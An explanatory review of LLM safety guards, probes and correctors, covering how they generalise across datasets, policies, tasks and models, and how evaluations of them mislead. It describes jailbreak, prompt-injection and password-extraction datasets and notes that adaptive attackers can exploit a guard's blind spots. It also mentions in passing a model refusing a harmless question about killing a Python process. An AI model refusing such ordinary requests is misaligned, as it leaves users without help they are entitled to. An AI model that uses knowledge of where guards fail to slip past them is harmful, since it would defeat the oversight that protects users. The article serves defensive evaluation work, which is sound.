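# Whether LLM safety modules generalise across tasks and datasets, and how they fit into compound AI systems

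## Safety modules and compound AI systems

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. LLMs power chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents. The companies that make them train them to refuse dangerous requests, and many developers also add a safety module, a separate component that detects or corrects harmful inputs, outputs or actions. It is often a classifier that labels messages safe or unsafe, and sometimes a smaller language model that rewrites bad answers. Researchers usually train and test these modules on a few public datasets. Other people then install them in systems where users write differently, the rules about harm differ, and the module runs alongside software its makers never tested it with. A module generalises if it still works under those conditions.

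Practitioners also use the word "guardrail". *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes the inputs or outputs of an LLM and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. This definition covers both filters that block requests and systems that alter replies until they are harmless.

### Why developers keep safety separate

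The most obvious reason to use safety modules outside the model is limited access. A business that rents a closed model through an application programming interface (API) can send and receive text but usually has little or no say in how the model is trained. Dong and colleagues list this and the cost of retraining among the reasons developers turned to external filters. A module that works on text alone can be used with any model that produces text.

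A separate module also leaves the main model unchanged. Safety training can make a model worse at the task its owner wants it for, which researchers call the alignment "tax". Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, add that protecting skills such as mathematics or the use of software tools often requires carefully balancing the training data. With an external module, the owner can train the main model for the task and leave safety to the module. The module can also be updated on its own when the policy, the written rules on which content or actions count as unsafe, differs between countries, regulators or customers. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) makes this separation a design requirement. The main model's own safety training is still useful, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in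 *ExpGuard*, describe external guards as a supplement to it.

The price is, to begin with, time and computing power. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the delay of a system with a filter at each end as a sum:

total delay = prompt filter + language model + response filter + 2 × network delay

The times add up because each step waits for the one before it, and the network term applies when the two filters run as outside services. Khatri and colleagues cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards. In *RealGuard*'s (2026) comparison, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took 29 milliseconds. GuardReasoner, which is the same size but writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, took 792. GuardReasoner was much better at recognising harmful requests, but the RealGuard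 model was slightly better still and took 57 milliseconds, so an accurate guard need not take most of a second.

A module is also one more part that can fail. A guard can wrongly turn away a harmless customer or let a harmful answer through, and a correction can spoil an answer that was fine. *Route, Don't Fix* (2026) reports results for a method that adjusts a model's choice of words during generation to make its answers more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised accuracy by 11.4 and 10.0 points for two sizes of Llama model. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it reduced accuracy to 0.9% on MedQA and 36.6% on PubMedQA, two sets of medical questions. MedQA is multiple-choice, and random guessing would score far above 0.9%, so the correction probably damaged the form of the answers as well as their content. These figures do not carry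 over to safety modules in general, because the method targets falsehood rather than harm and works inside the generation step. They do show that an always-on correction can sharply reduce accuracy outside the setting where it helped.

### The types of module

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. An input-side guard runs before the main model. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a very lightweight version. A 33-million-parameter language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, a simple classifier uses them to allow or block the prompt, and a blocked user gets a stock reply.

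On the output side, the guard receives the prompt *x* and the main model's answer *y*. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes the simplest form of this setup, in which the user gets *y* if the guard labels the pair safe and a fixed refusal otherwise. Each answer therefore requires a full run of both models, which is a serious burden on a phone.

An input guard can assess only the request, while an output guard can assess the request and the response together. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues for labelling the exchange as a whole, since a good answer can neutralise the risk in a bad question. For instance, someone may ask how to hurt a colleague and get a reply that calms the situation. Some guards check both prompts and responses. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains one that labels the prompt and the response,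 and separately reports whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label matters because a response can be harmless and still fail the user, as when a model refuses to answer the paper's example question, "How to kill a Python process?", which is only about stopping a program.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. Khatri and colleagues fed a classifier with 12.6 million parameters the 4,096 activation values that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, produces at its last layer for the last token of a prompt. The probe ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically needed 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its answer. The two run at the same time, so the probe adds practically no delay. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) applied the idea to every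 token of an answer as the model writes it, with a serving overhead below 0.5%.

A correction module, or corrector, takes a query and an upstream model's draft answer and returns a safer or better answer. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such correctors and attached each one, without further training, to 11 upstream models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were available only through an API.

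Campbell and colleagues built a router to choose between several correctors. It assigns a draft to one of six categories of harm, such as violence or social bias, and switches on the corrector for that category. If it finds no harm, the user gets the draft unchanged. The single router replaces several separate detectors. The router and the correctors are all adapters, small sets of extra weights on top of the upstream model, and they reuse the model's computation on the conversation. The design handles only one harm per response, so a reply that is both violent and bigoted gets a single correction.

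The modules that need the least compute lose some of the benefit of being separate, because they depend on the model's internals. A probe needs the model's activations and an adapter needs its weights, and a customer with only API access normally has neither. The Sing Team had to fit its probe separately to each of 29 open models. A guard that reads text is slower but can be plugged into different models, though that doesn't guarantee it will work equally well with each.

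### How a safety dataset comes about

A safety module learns what it can do from examples. A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, usually with responses, with a label for each item. Four such datasets recur in this field.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 16,851, mainly from people's attempts to provoke a chatbot | Written by Alpaca-7B | More than 70 crowdworkers; 14 harm categories |
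| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600, over three-quarters written by models | Written by three Alpaca models of 7 or 8 billion parameters | People and AI jointly; 19 harm categories, three levels of severity |
| HarmfulQA | 1,960 questions on 10 topics | A safe and an unsafe conversation for each question | Fixed by the side of the pair |
| WildGuardMix | Mostly model-written, plus some from real users and older datasets | Written by several models, on instruction to comply or refuse | GPT-4 for most training items, people for the test set |

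BeaverTails is an example of the older method. Ji and colleagues took the opening questions from conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from an AI assistant made by Anthropic. They had Alpaca-7B, a small model with weak safety training, answer each question several times, with its randomness increased to vary the answers. Crowdworkers then checked each question-answer pair against the 14 harm categories and labelled it safe only if it fell into none of them. The workers agreed with one another on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time, so some of the apparent error in a module trained on such labels comes from disagreement among people.

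In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues also had models write many of the dataset's prompts. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model safety guidelines and sample prompts for each category, and asked it for three versions of a request, ranging from minor to severe harm. HarmfulQA, which has 1,960 questions according to *IterAlign* (2024), pairs a safe ("blue") conversation with an unsafe ("red") one. This makes it convenient for training correctors, since the red reply can serve as the draft and the blue one as its correction.

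Rao and colleagues designed WildGuardMix to combine plain harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Of the 86,759 training items, 1,888 (about 2%) are prompts from real conversations with chatbots. To check GPT-4's labels, the team had people label a sample of 500 items. Their labels matched GPT-4's on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. The test set's labels are better evidence because three annotators labelled each item, but the test items came from the same generating process as most of the training data.

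The wider field looks similar. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that about half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few contained natural conversations between users and LLMs, and 113 were in English only. Of the 59 datasets that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones. Datasets with different names can therefore share a source. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix both draw on Anthropic's red-teaming data, so a guard that is trained on one and does well on the other has not been tested on entirely new material.

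Since then, language models have taken over more of the labelling. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a pool of 1.9 million raw samples from existing sources, with an LLM as the annotator. Choi and colleagues had three LLMs from different companies vote on each item in finance, medicine and law, and kept an item only if at least two chose exactly the same category of harm. This removed 4.8% of the items. Such a filter removes errors, but it also removes cases that are truly hard to classify, which users will still produce. Campbell and colleagues relabelled BeaverTails, HarmfulQA and a SafeRLHF dataset with an existing guard model, Granite Guardian, so the router in effect uses Granite Guardian's definition of harm.

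### Compound AI systems

Most products that use these modules contain more than a model and a filter. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) define a compound AI system as one that tackles its task through several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools. They contrast this with a single model, which is only a statistical device, such as one that predicts the next piece of text. One reason they give for building compound systems is control, since training cannot guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, but a developer can filter its outputs. They also warn that a chatbot with a content filter, which counts as a compound system, can have security risks that the individual models do not have.

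*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2026) describes a compound AI system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the other components and *D* the design that connects them. The design matters because two systems with identical parts can give a safety module different text to judge if the module comes before the retriever in one and after it in the other.

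An online shop's customer-support assistant might have a retriever, a language model, a safety module, a tool that issues refunds, and a memory of past conversations. A customer writes that the kettle she bought three weeks ago gave her a shock and that she wants her money back. The retriever finds the refund terms and the kettle's product page in the shop's documents, and the memory supplies a note that she had another refund in the spring. The language model receives all this together with her message, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It then drafts a reply and prepares a call to the refund tool, which will refund her if the call goes through.

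The shop has to decide where to put the safety module, which could check the customer's message, the retrieved pages, the draft reply or the refund call. Each check takes time. Zaharia and colleagues imagine a system with 100 milliseconds to share between its retriever and its model; a guard that takes 29 milliseconds would use nearly a third of that. A module trained on BeaverTails also seems poorly suited to checking the refund call, which contains an order number and an amount but no offensive words. Whether the call is harmful depends on the refund terms and on what happened in the spring.

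The module could fail in two ways, which call for different evidence. It may fail simply because the shop's customers and rules are unlike its training data, which is a concern even for plain text. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on PKU-SafeRLHF that caught 94% of that dataset's unsafe pairs, while Llama Guard caught 59% and OpenAI's Moderation API 5%. The other tools follow different policies, so the gap doesn't measure their quality, but a buyer could not have predicted those numbers from the tools' results elsewhere. Alternatively, the module may work well on the shop's messages alone but fail when they are surrounded by retrieved pages, old notes and tool calls.

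## What it means for a safety module to generalise, and how this is measured

A claim that a safety module generalises should specify what the module generalises across. Five kinds of change are worth distinguishing, because a module can cope with one and fail at another, and each needs its own test.

### Five kinds of change

A new dataset has texts from a different source, but the policy and the task stay the same. For a guard trained on BeaverTails' provocative questions, the online shop's messages about broken kettles are a new dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) tests this kind of generalisation by holding out whole datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) defines it for datasets *D*₁ to *D*ₖ as training a classifier on all of them except *D*ᵢ, scoring it on *D*ᵢ, and repeating this for every *i*. Setting aside a random share of the items is more common, but it is an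 easier test because the classifier has already seen other items from each dataset and can learn their format and wording. Fomin's scores were clearly lower under LODO than with a random split.

A new kind of failure is a category of harm or error that the training data did not contain. Suppose a guard trained on examples of violence, hate speech and fraud is given a message encouraging an eating disorder. The evaluator removes every example of that kind from the training data, including any filed under another heading, and measures how many the guard still detects. Holding out a category is different from holding out a dataset, which may contain only harms the guard was trained on. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier probe, was trained without some types of attack, but its training and test items came from the same datasets.

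A change of policy can change the correct label for the same text. A request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults is safe under a general policy printed in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison of guards by a company that tests AI models, but a homework helper for children would have to refuse it. To test whether a module adapts to a new policy, the evaluator labels one set of texts under both policies, gives the module the new one and checks its answers on the texts whose label changed. The other texts are little use for this test, because a module that ignored the new policy would still get them right.

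A new task changes what the module has to judge, most often from a text to an action. A guard may recognise a message asking how to get a fraudulent refund from a shop but miss the tool call that carries out the fraud. To test for this, an evaluator presents the same case in both forms. *UniGuard* (2026) describes cases written as a prompt, a response, a conversation, a log of one agent's actions and a log of several agents' actions. One of its measures, Same-Case@k, checks whether the *k* examples that the model retrieves as most similar to a given item include another version of the same case. This measures whether the model represents the versions similarly, but not whether its verdicts are correct, so the evaluator also needs the error rates for each form.

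The last change is a new upstream model or other component, as when the shop replaces its language model but keeps its guard. To test this, the evaluator keeps the inputs fixed and swaps only that component. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does this for probes. It freezes the probe and its threshold, runs the same safe items through the model before and after an update, and compares the two false-positive rates as a ratio, where 1 means no change. For output guards and correctors, someone must also label the new model's answers, because they will differ even if the customers' messages stay the same. Without those labels, a fall in the number of flags might only mean that the new model writes safer replies.

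The changes often happen together. A hospital that buys a guard built for a general chatbot will use it on new texts and under new rules, and perhaps with a new upstream model. A trial on the hospital's own data will show whether the guard works there, but if it fails, only tests that change one thing at a time can show why.

### Attackers and familiar benchmarks

None of these tests measures robustness to adaptive attackers, who study the guard's mistakes and choose their words to exploit them. A guard that misjudges one message in 10,000 is doing well on ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly. Fomin treats poor generalisation and vulnerability to adaptive attacks as separate weaknesses and recommends checking for both before release.

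*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Although these prompts are hostile, the test was not adversarial in this sense, because nobody adjusted the prompts to the detector. The results therefore concern a fixed collection of unusual texts.

High scores on many benchmarks can also be mistaken for generalisation. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report results on 13 tests in *GuardReasoner*. They trained their guard on the training portions of WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxicChat (real messages to a public chatbot), and six of the tests use the test portions of the same datasets. A seventh, SafeRLHF, shares its pool of prompts with BeaverTails, as Choi and colleagues point out. The other six tests, from four sources, give evidence about performance on new datasets,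 but the headline average covers all 13.

### Measures for detectors

A detector can miss an unsafe case or flag a safe one. The common measures count these errors in different ways:

recall = unsafe cases flagged / all unsafe cases

false-positive rate = safe cases flagged / all safe cases

precision = unsafe cases flagged / all cases flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is also called the true-positive rate. Some authors report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

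Most detectors compute a score for each case and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The operating point is the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

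Tehabsim and colleagues describe the usual method for choosing a detector's threshold, which is to run the detector on a set of safe prompts, decide what share α of them it may wrongly flag, and set the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. For α = 1%, this is the 99th percentile of the safe scores. The method needs a fair number of prompts because only the highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. With 200 prompts, the top 5% is ten prompts and the top 1% is two. They estimate that a 5% threshold set on 200 prompts could produce a false-positive rate of up to about 9% by chance.

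Suppose a guard's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for benign messages and 3 for harmful ones. About 1% of benign messages score above a threshold of 2.33. This threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so about 75% of harmful messages score above it. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random benign one. The difference between their scores has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

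Now suppose a new group of customers writes in a way that adds 0.5 to the score of every message, harmful or not. The order of the messages stays the same, so AUROC does too, but the operating point moves.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 lower | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |

On 100,000 benign messages a day, the upward shift raises wrongly flagged messages from about 1,000 to about 3,400. The downward shift is harder to notice because customers complain less, even though the guard misses 43% of the harmful messages. Shifts of this size are plausible. For one of Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors, thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on curated prompts gave rates of 11.6% to 27.2% on real users' prompts.

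AUROC can mislead even without a shift, because real scores seldom follow normal curves. On one group of jailbreaks, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but a recall of 11.4% at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. If the scores had followed two normal curves with that AUROC, recall would have been about 72%. Most of the harmful scores evidently sat just below the threshold, since lowering it enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% brought recall to 100%.

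A score can also rank cases well but estimate probability poorly. *CorrectGuard* (2026) evaluates models that estimate how likely a guard's verdict is to be right. On 13 held-out datasets, these models were good at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, but even the best-calibrated pairing's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.5 therefore may not mean "more likely than not", and buyers need results at a fixed threshold as well as AUROC. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard was only competitive with the leading guards at ranking unsafe examples, but it did best across the held-out datasets at a fixed threshold.

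### When harm is rare

When harmful prompts are rare, most of the prompts a guard flags can be harmless, even if the guard has high recall and a low false-positive rate. For example, a guard might have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in a service where 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the guard flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged prompts, or about 8%, are harmful, so a reviewer would read about eleven harmless prompts for each harmful one.

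F1 also rises and falls with the share of harmful prompts, because it includes precision. On a test set that is half harmful, this guard would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. Its F1 would be 0.89 on a set with 7% harmful prompts, roughly the share in ToxicChat, and 0.15 in the service above. F1 scores from datasets with different mixes are therefore not comparable, since they differ even when the guard's error rates are the same. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the mix, and a buyer who knows roughly how rare harmful prompts are can use them to estimate precision.

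### How evaluators score correctors

A corrector returns text, and there is no single correct text to compare it with. Evaluators usually show a judge the upstream model's draft and the corrected answer and ask which is better. The judge may be a person or a language model. For Aligner, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 judge first and people check its verdicts, and they reported a net rate:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

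A corrector with a net rate of 20% may have improved 20 answers in 100 and left the other 80 as good as they were, or it may have improved 60 and made 40 worse. The net rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the shop would want to know which corrector it was buying.

Harm and helpfulness should be judged separately, because a corrector that replaced every draft with a refusal would score very well on harm. Ji and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answer was more harmful and, in a separate prompt, which was more helpful, ignoring safety. The measured gain in helpfulness depends heavily on the choice of questions. Their headline figure for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, a 68.9% gain in helpfulness, is the average across a set of emotional conversations and a set of dialogues to summarise. The average gain on the two sets of safety prompts was 21.9%.

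Both of GPT-4's instructions also discouraged ties, which are rare in direct comparison anyway. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge declared a tie 3.9% of the time when it compared two answers directly, against 59.8% when it scored each separately. Direct comparison also led to better choices there. But a good corrector leaves many drafts almost unchanged, and a judge that has to pick between two nearly identical answers will pick on some other basis. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists known biases of model judges, including the order of the answers, their length, their style and their similarity to the judge's own writing. If the forced choices are random, they add equal numbers of wins and losses and the net rate is about right, but if the corrected answer always comes second or is always longer, they can add up to a gain that isn't real.

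The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 wordings on the same set of answers. For requests about copyrighted material, the category with the largest swing, the share of answers judged harmful differed by 39.6 percentage points between the strictest and most lenient wordings. Human judges are a better but imperfect check. In Ji and colleagues' spot checks, the crowdworkers agreed with the quality inspectors 82% of the time and with the research team 80% of the time. The annotators also worked from GPT-4's verdict and reasoning, which probably biased them towards that verdict.

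What the net rate leaves out is easier to see if one sorts the drafts by whether they were good to begin with. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) does this for models that revise their own answers to factual and reasoning questions. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong one can become right or stay wrong. The same bookkeeping works for safety. Let *s* be the share of drafts that were already safe, the fix rate the share of unsafe drafts that the corrector makes safe, and the break rate the share of safe drafts that it makes unsafe. Then

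change in the share of safe answers = (1 − *s*) × fix rate − *s* × break rate

Suppose a corrector fixes 80% of unsafe drafts and makes 2% of safe drafts unsafe. If 60% of the drafts are safe, it raises the share of safe answers by about 31 percentage points. If 99% are safe, it lowers the share by about 1 point, because there are few unsafe drafts to fix. It has no net effect when about 97.6% of the drafts are safe. A corrector that performs very well when tested on provocative questions to a weak model can therefore make answers slightly less safe when used with a strong model and ordinary customers.

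A safety module can also make a safe draft less useful while keeping it harmless. One way to look for this is to count edits to answers that needed none. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model's text away from harmful concepts, reports that the method edited about 63% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in harmful responses and about 11% of those in safe ones. The method therefore acts mostly where it should, but an evaluator still has to compare the helpfulness of safe drafts before and after editing to learn whether the edits made them worse.

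### What averages and large samples conceal

Most papers on guards test them on several datasets and report an average. The weights in that average can decide the result. Liu and colleagues compare how well guards judge responses on five datasets, weighting each dataset by its number of items. Two of the guards are Llama Guard 3 and BeaverDam, which was trained on BeaverTails. Their F1 scores, in percent, are as follows.

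| | BeaverDam | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (3,021 items) | 89.9 | 67.8 |
| SafeRLHF (2,000) | 72.1 | 44.4 |
| WildGuardTest (1,768) | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| HarmBench (602) | 58.4 | 85.1 |
| XSTest (446) | 83.6 | 87.7 |
| Average weighted by items | 76.6 | 65.0 |
| Average with equal weights | 73.5 | 71.1 |

BeaverDam leads by almost 12 points in the average weighted by dataset size and by about 2 with equal weights. But Llama Guard 3 scores higher on all three datasets from other projects, so a buyer learns most from the separate results for each dataset. The weighted average mainly reflects BeaverTails' size and SafeRLHF's similarity to it. Equal weights count XSTest's 446 items as much as BeaverTails' 3,021, but they prevent dataset size from deciding the winner. Artificial Analysis weights its three datasets equally for this reason, since ToxicChat supplies 5,083 of its 7,232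 prompts.

A large number of prompts also gives a false sense of precision. The five datasets above hold 7,837 items, and if those were independent draws from the traffic a guard will receive, the margin of error on an accuracy figure would be about 1 percentage point. But the precision of a claim about new datasets depends on how much results vary between datasets, and there are only five. The largest GuardReasoner model's F1 on them ranges from 70.0 to 94.3. The plain average is 83.1, and a rough 95% interval for the average over datasets of this sort runs from about 72 to 95. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the five datasets as a random and independent selection, and two of them share their prompts. Labelling another 10,000 items from BeaverTails would narrow the interval by almost nothing.

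Some datasets are also less informative than their size suggests because they contain only malicious or only benign prompts. Fomin's benchmark has 105,000 prompts in 17 datasets, after merging two that were nearly the same. Six of the 17 are purely malicious and five purely benign. An evaluator can measure recall but not the false positive rate on a purely malicious dataset, and the reverse on a purely benign one. AUROC is undefined on both kinds because it compares malicious prompts with benign ones. Only the other six datasets let an evaluator measure both types of error on texts from one source. Pooling all 17 makes AUROC computable, but many of the comparisons are then between a malicious prompt from one source and a benign prompt from another, which a detector can tell apart by format alone.

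### Errors in the labels

All these measures treat the labels as correct. Liu and colleagues had three annotators relabel cases where their guard, GuardReasoner, disagreed with the label. The annotators could see the guard's verdict and explanation. Their corrections raised the average F1 on harmful responses from 80.8 to 85.4 for the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and from 65.0 to 66.9 for Llama Guard 3.

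The rise for Llama Guard 3 suggests that some of the original labels were wrong, since the annotators were not looking for its errors. The larger rise for GuardReasoner is weaker evidence. The annotators never reviewed cases where GuardReasoner and the label were wrong in the same direction, so relabelling could turn its errors into successes but rarely the reverse. The explanations may also have persuaded the annotators. The correction widened the gap between the two guards from 15.8 points to 18.6, but this procedure cannot show how much of the increase is real. A fairer check would relabel a random sample without showing the annotators any guard's output.

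Label noise of this kind limits how finely scores can be compared. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) finds that a set of reference labels agrees with the human labels on 92.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF items and 93.0% of the WildGuardMix items. A classifier that reproduced the reference labels perfectly would therefore score 92% or 93% against the human labels. When guards score near that level, a difference of a point or two may reflect only which set of labels each guard matches more closely.

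*CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of ToxicChat and traces many of the disputed labels to differences in the question being asked, rather than to mistakes. If a user tries to trick a chatbot and the chatbot refuses, the exchange is unsafe when judged by the user's intent and safe when judged by whether the reply broke a rule. Policies also differ on sexual content that is explicit but gives no instructions. Merging datasets multiplies such cases. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine datasets under one set of categories and found that simply translating the old labels introduced errors. Three language models then relabelled every sample, and people reviewed the 12,327 still in dispute.

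Reviewers dispute some labels much less often. When graduate students reviewed all 1,000 agent logs in *ATBench* (2026), they changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. They made far more changes to the finer labels, including 67 to the type of failure among roughly 500 unsafe logs. Automatic filters had already screened the logs and may have removed the doubtful cases, so people might agree less often about logs from a working system.

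### What a pooled ranking of guards can say

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) illustrates many of these problems. It tests 14 open guards on a pool of 79,331 items from four datasets and ranks them by recall. The table shows recall for four of the guards on the whole pool and on three of its parts. The false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

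| Guard | Recall, whole pool | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (1st) | 84% | 80% | 95% | 55% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (2nd) | 77% | 73% | 88% | 100% | 31% |
| WildGuard (3rd) | 74% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12th) | 33% | 22% | 63% | 93% | 11% |

RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores, supplies 85% of the items and all the safe ones. Its items count as unsafe if the average score of the prompt and its continuation exceeds 0.5. The guards classified only the prompts, so some labels may depend on text the guards did not receive. The pooled ranking thus largely measures agreement with one toxicity scorer. Of the 154 forbidden requests that Harsh and colleagues kept from StrongREJECT, Llama Guard 4 caught 93% and Qwen Guard 55%, but those requests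 make up 0.2% of the pool and barely affect the ranking. Llama Guard 4 also caught 81% of the violent items but only 12% of the profane ones, and a guard designed for serious hazards may be intended to let swearing pass.

Ranking by recall also favours guards that flag many items. Harsh and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for some products, but a program that flagged every item would rank first, with 100% recall. Because 54.7% of the pool is unsafe, it would also have an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guards. Qwen Guard wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe items, a rate few companies would accept.

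Small set-up decisions greatly changed the guards' results. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered the model's recall to 47%, raised its precision from 69% to 89%, and placed it tenth. They also told GuardReasoner, which was trained to reason before answering, to reply with a single word, and it came tenth. Their "ROC-AUC" column appears to be the average of recall and specificity at one threshold, so it is not comparable with the AUROC values in other papers.

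The ranking supports some conclusions. Nemotron Safety had higher recall than WildGuard and a lower false-positive rate, so it was better on this pool however one weights the two kinds of error. The order of the top five by recall stayed essentially the same when Harsh and colleagues varied the toxicity cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7. MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier, caught less than a fifth of the unsafe items in each of the four datasets, so it would rank well only under an unusual weighting. Qwen Guard caught more unsafe items than Nemotron Safety but also wrongly flagged more safe ones, so the better choice between them depends on how much each error matters.

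The middle positions in such a list are the least reliable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks language models rather than guards, and finds that the models at the extremes mostly kept their places across evaluations, while one model in the middle moved across nine positions. Artificial Analysis made its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and included NVIDIA's own guards. It plots recall against specificity for each dataset and declines to name a single best guard. The useful figures for the shop would be the false-positive rate on messages like its customers' and the recall on the few harms it expects, but no public ranking contains either.

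## Why classifiers fail on new datasets

A safety classifier learns to use whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may be something other than harm. Developers often build this data by labelling every item in a collection of attacks "harmful" and every item in a collection of ordinary text "safe". Any feature that reveals which collection a text came from, such as its layout or a stock phrase, then predicts the label perfectly. A feature that works only because of how the dataset was built is called a dataset shortcut.

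One example is Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. In the version Fomin used, all 10,114 prompts are attacks, and all include the same instructions, which give the chatbot a password and tell it to keep the password secret. A classifier could label every prompt correctly by recognising those instructions and ignoring what the user wrote. It would then flag a harmless question to the same chatbot, and might miss an attempt to get a password out of a different one. Testing the classifier on a random sample of Mosscap would not reveal the problem, because the test prompts contain the same instructions.

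### Probes trained on two datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven open models, using Alpaca, a dataset of harmless everyday instructions, and one harmful dataset. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of new items from the same two datasets, but did far worse on harmful requests from elsewhere. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 15.2% of the requests in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.4% and 0.5%, so using a larger model did not help. Training on questions from BeaverTails gave better results, but no probe caught even half of the requests in either AdvBench or HarmBench.

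Naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as probes when the test items came from the same datasets as the training items. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Near-perfect accuracy on such data is therefore little evidence that a probe recognises harm.

To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o then reworded these harmless requests, the probes flagged at most 17%, which suggests that they had learned the form of the requests. The rewording may also have lowered the rate by making the requests look more like the harmless training data from Alpaca, which an OpenAI model also generated. Individual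 words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently.

Hate-speech researchers encountered this problem before LLM guards existed. *All You Need Is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) reproduced seven hate-speech classifiers and found that they worked well only on the type of data they were trained on. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) traced part of the problem to how researchers collected their data. In one widely used Twitter dataset, a handful of accounts had written most of the abusive tweets. Words such as "football" and "commentator" also predicted abuse, because many of the sexist tweets were about female football presenters. Scores fell sharply when the evaluation reduced such biases.

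### Holding out a whole dataset

Most safety classifiers learn from more than two datasets, and a wider mix might make shortcuts less useful. Fomin tested this with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The 47% of prompts that are malicious include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or other text that a model processes. For each of four models, Fomin trained linear probes, which score a prompt by a weighted sum of the model's activations.

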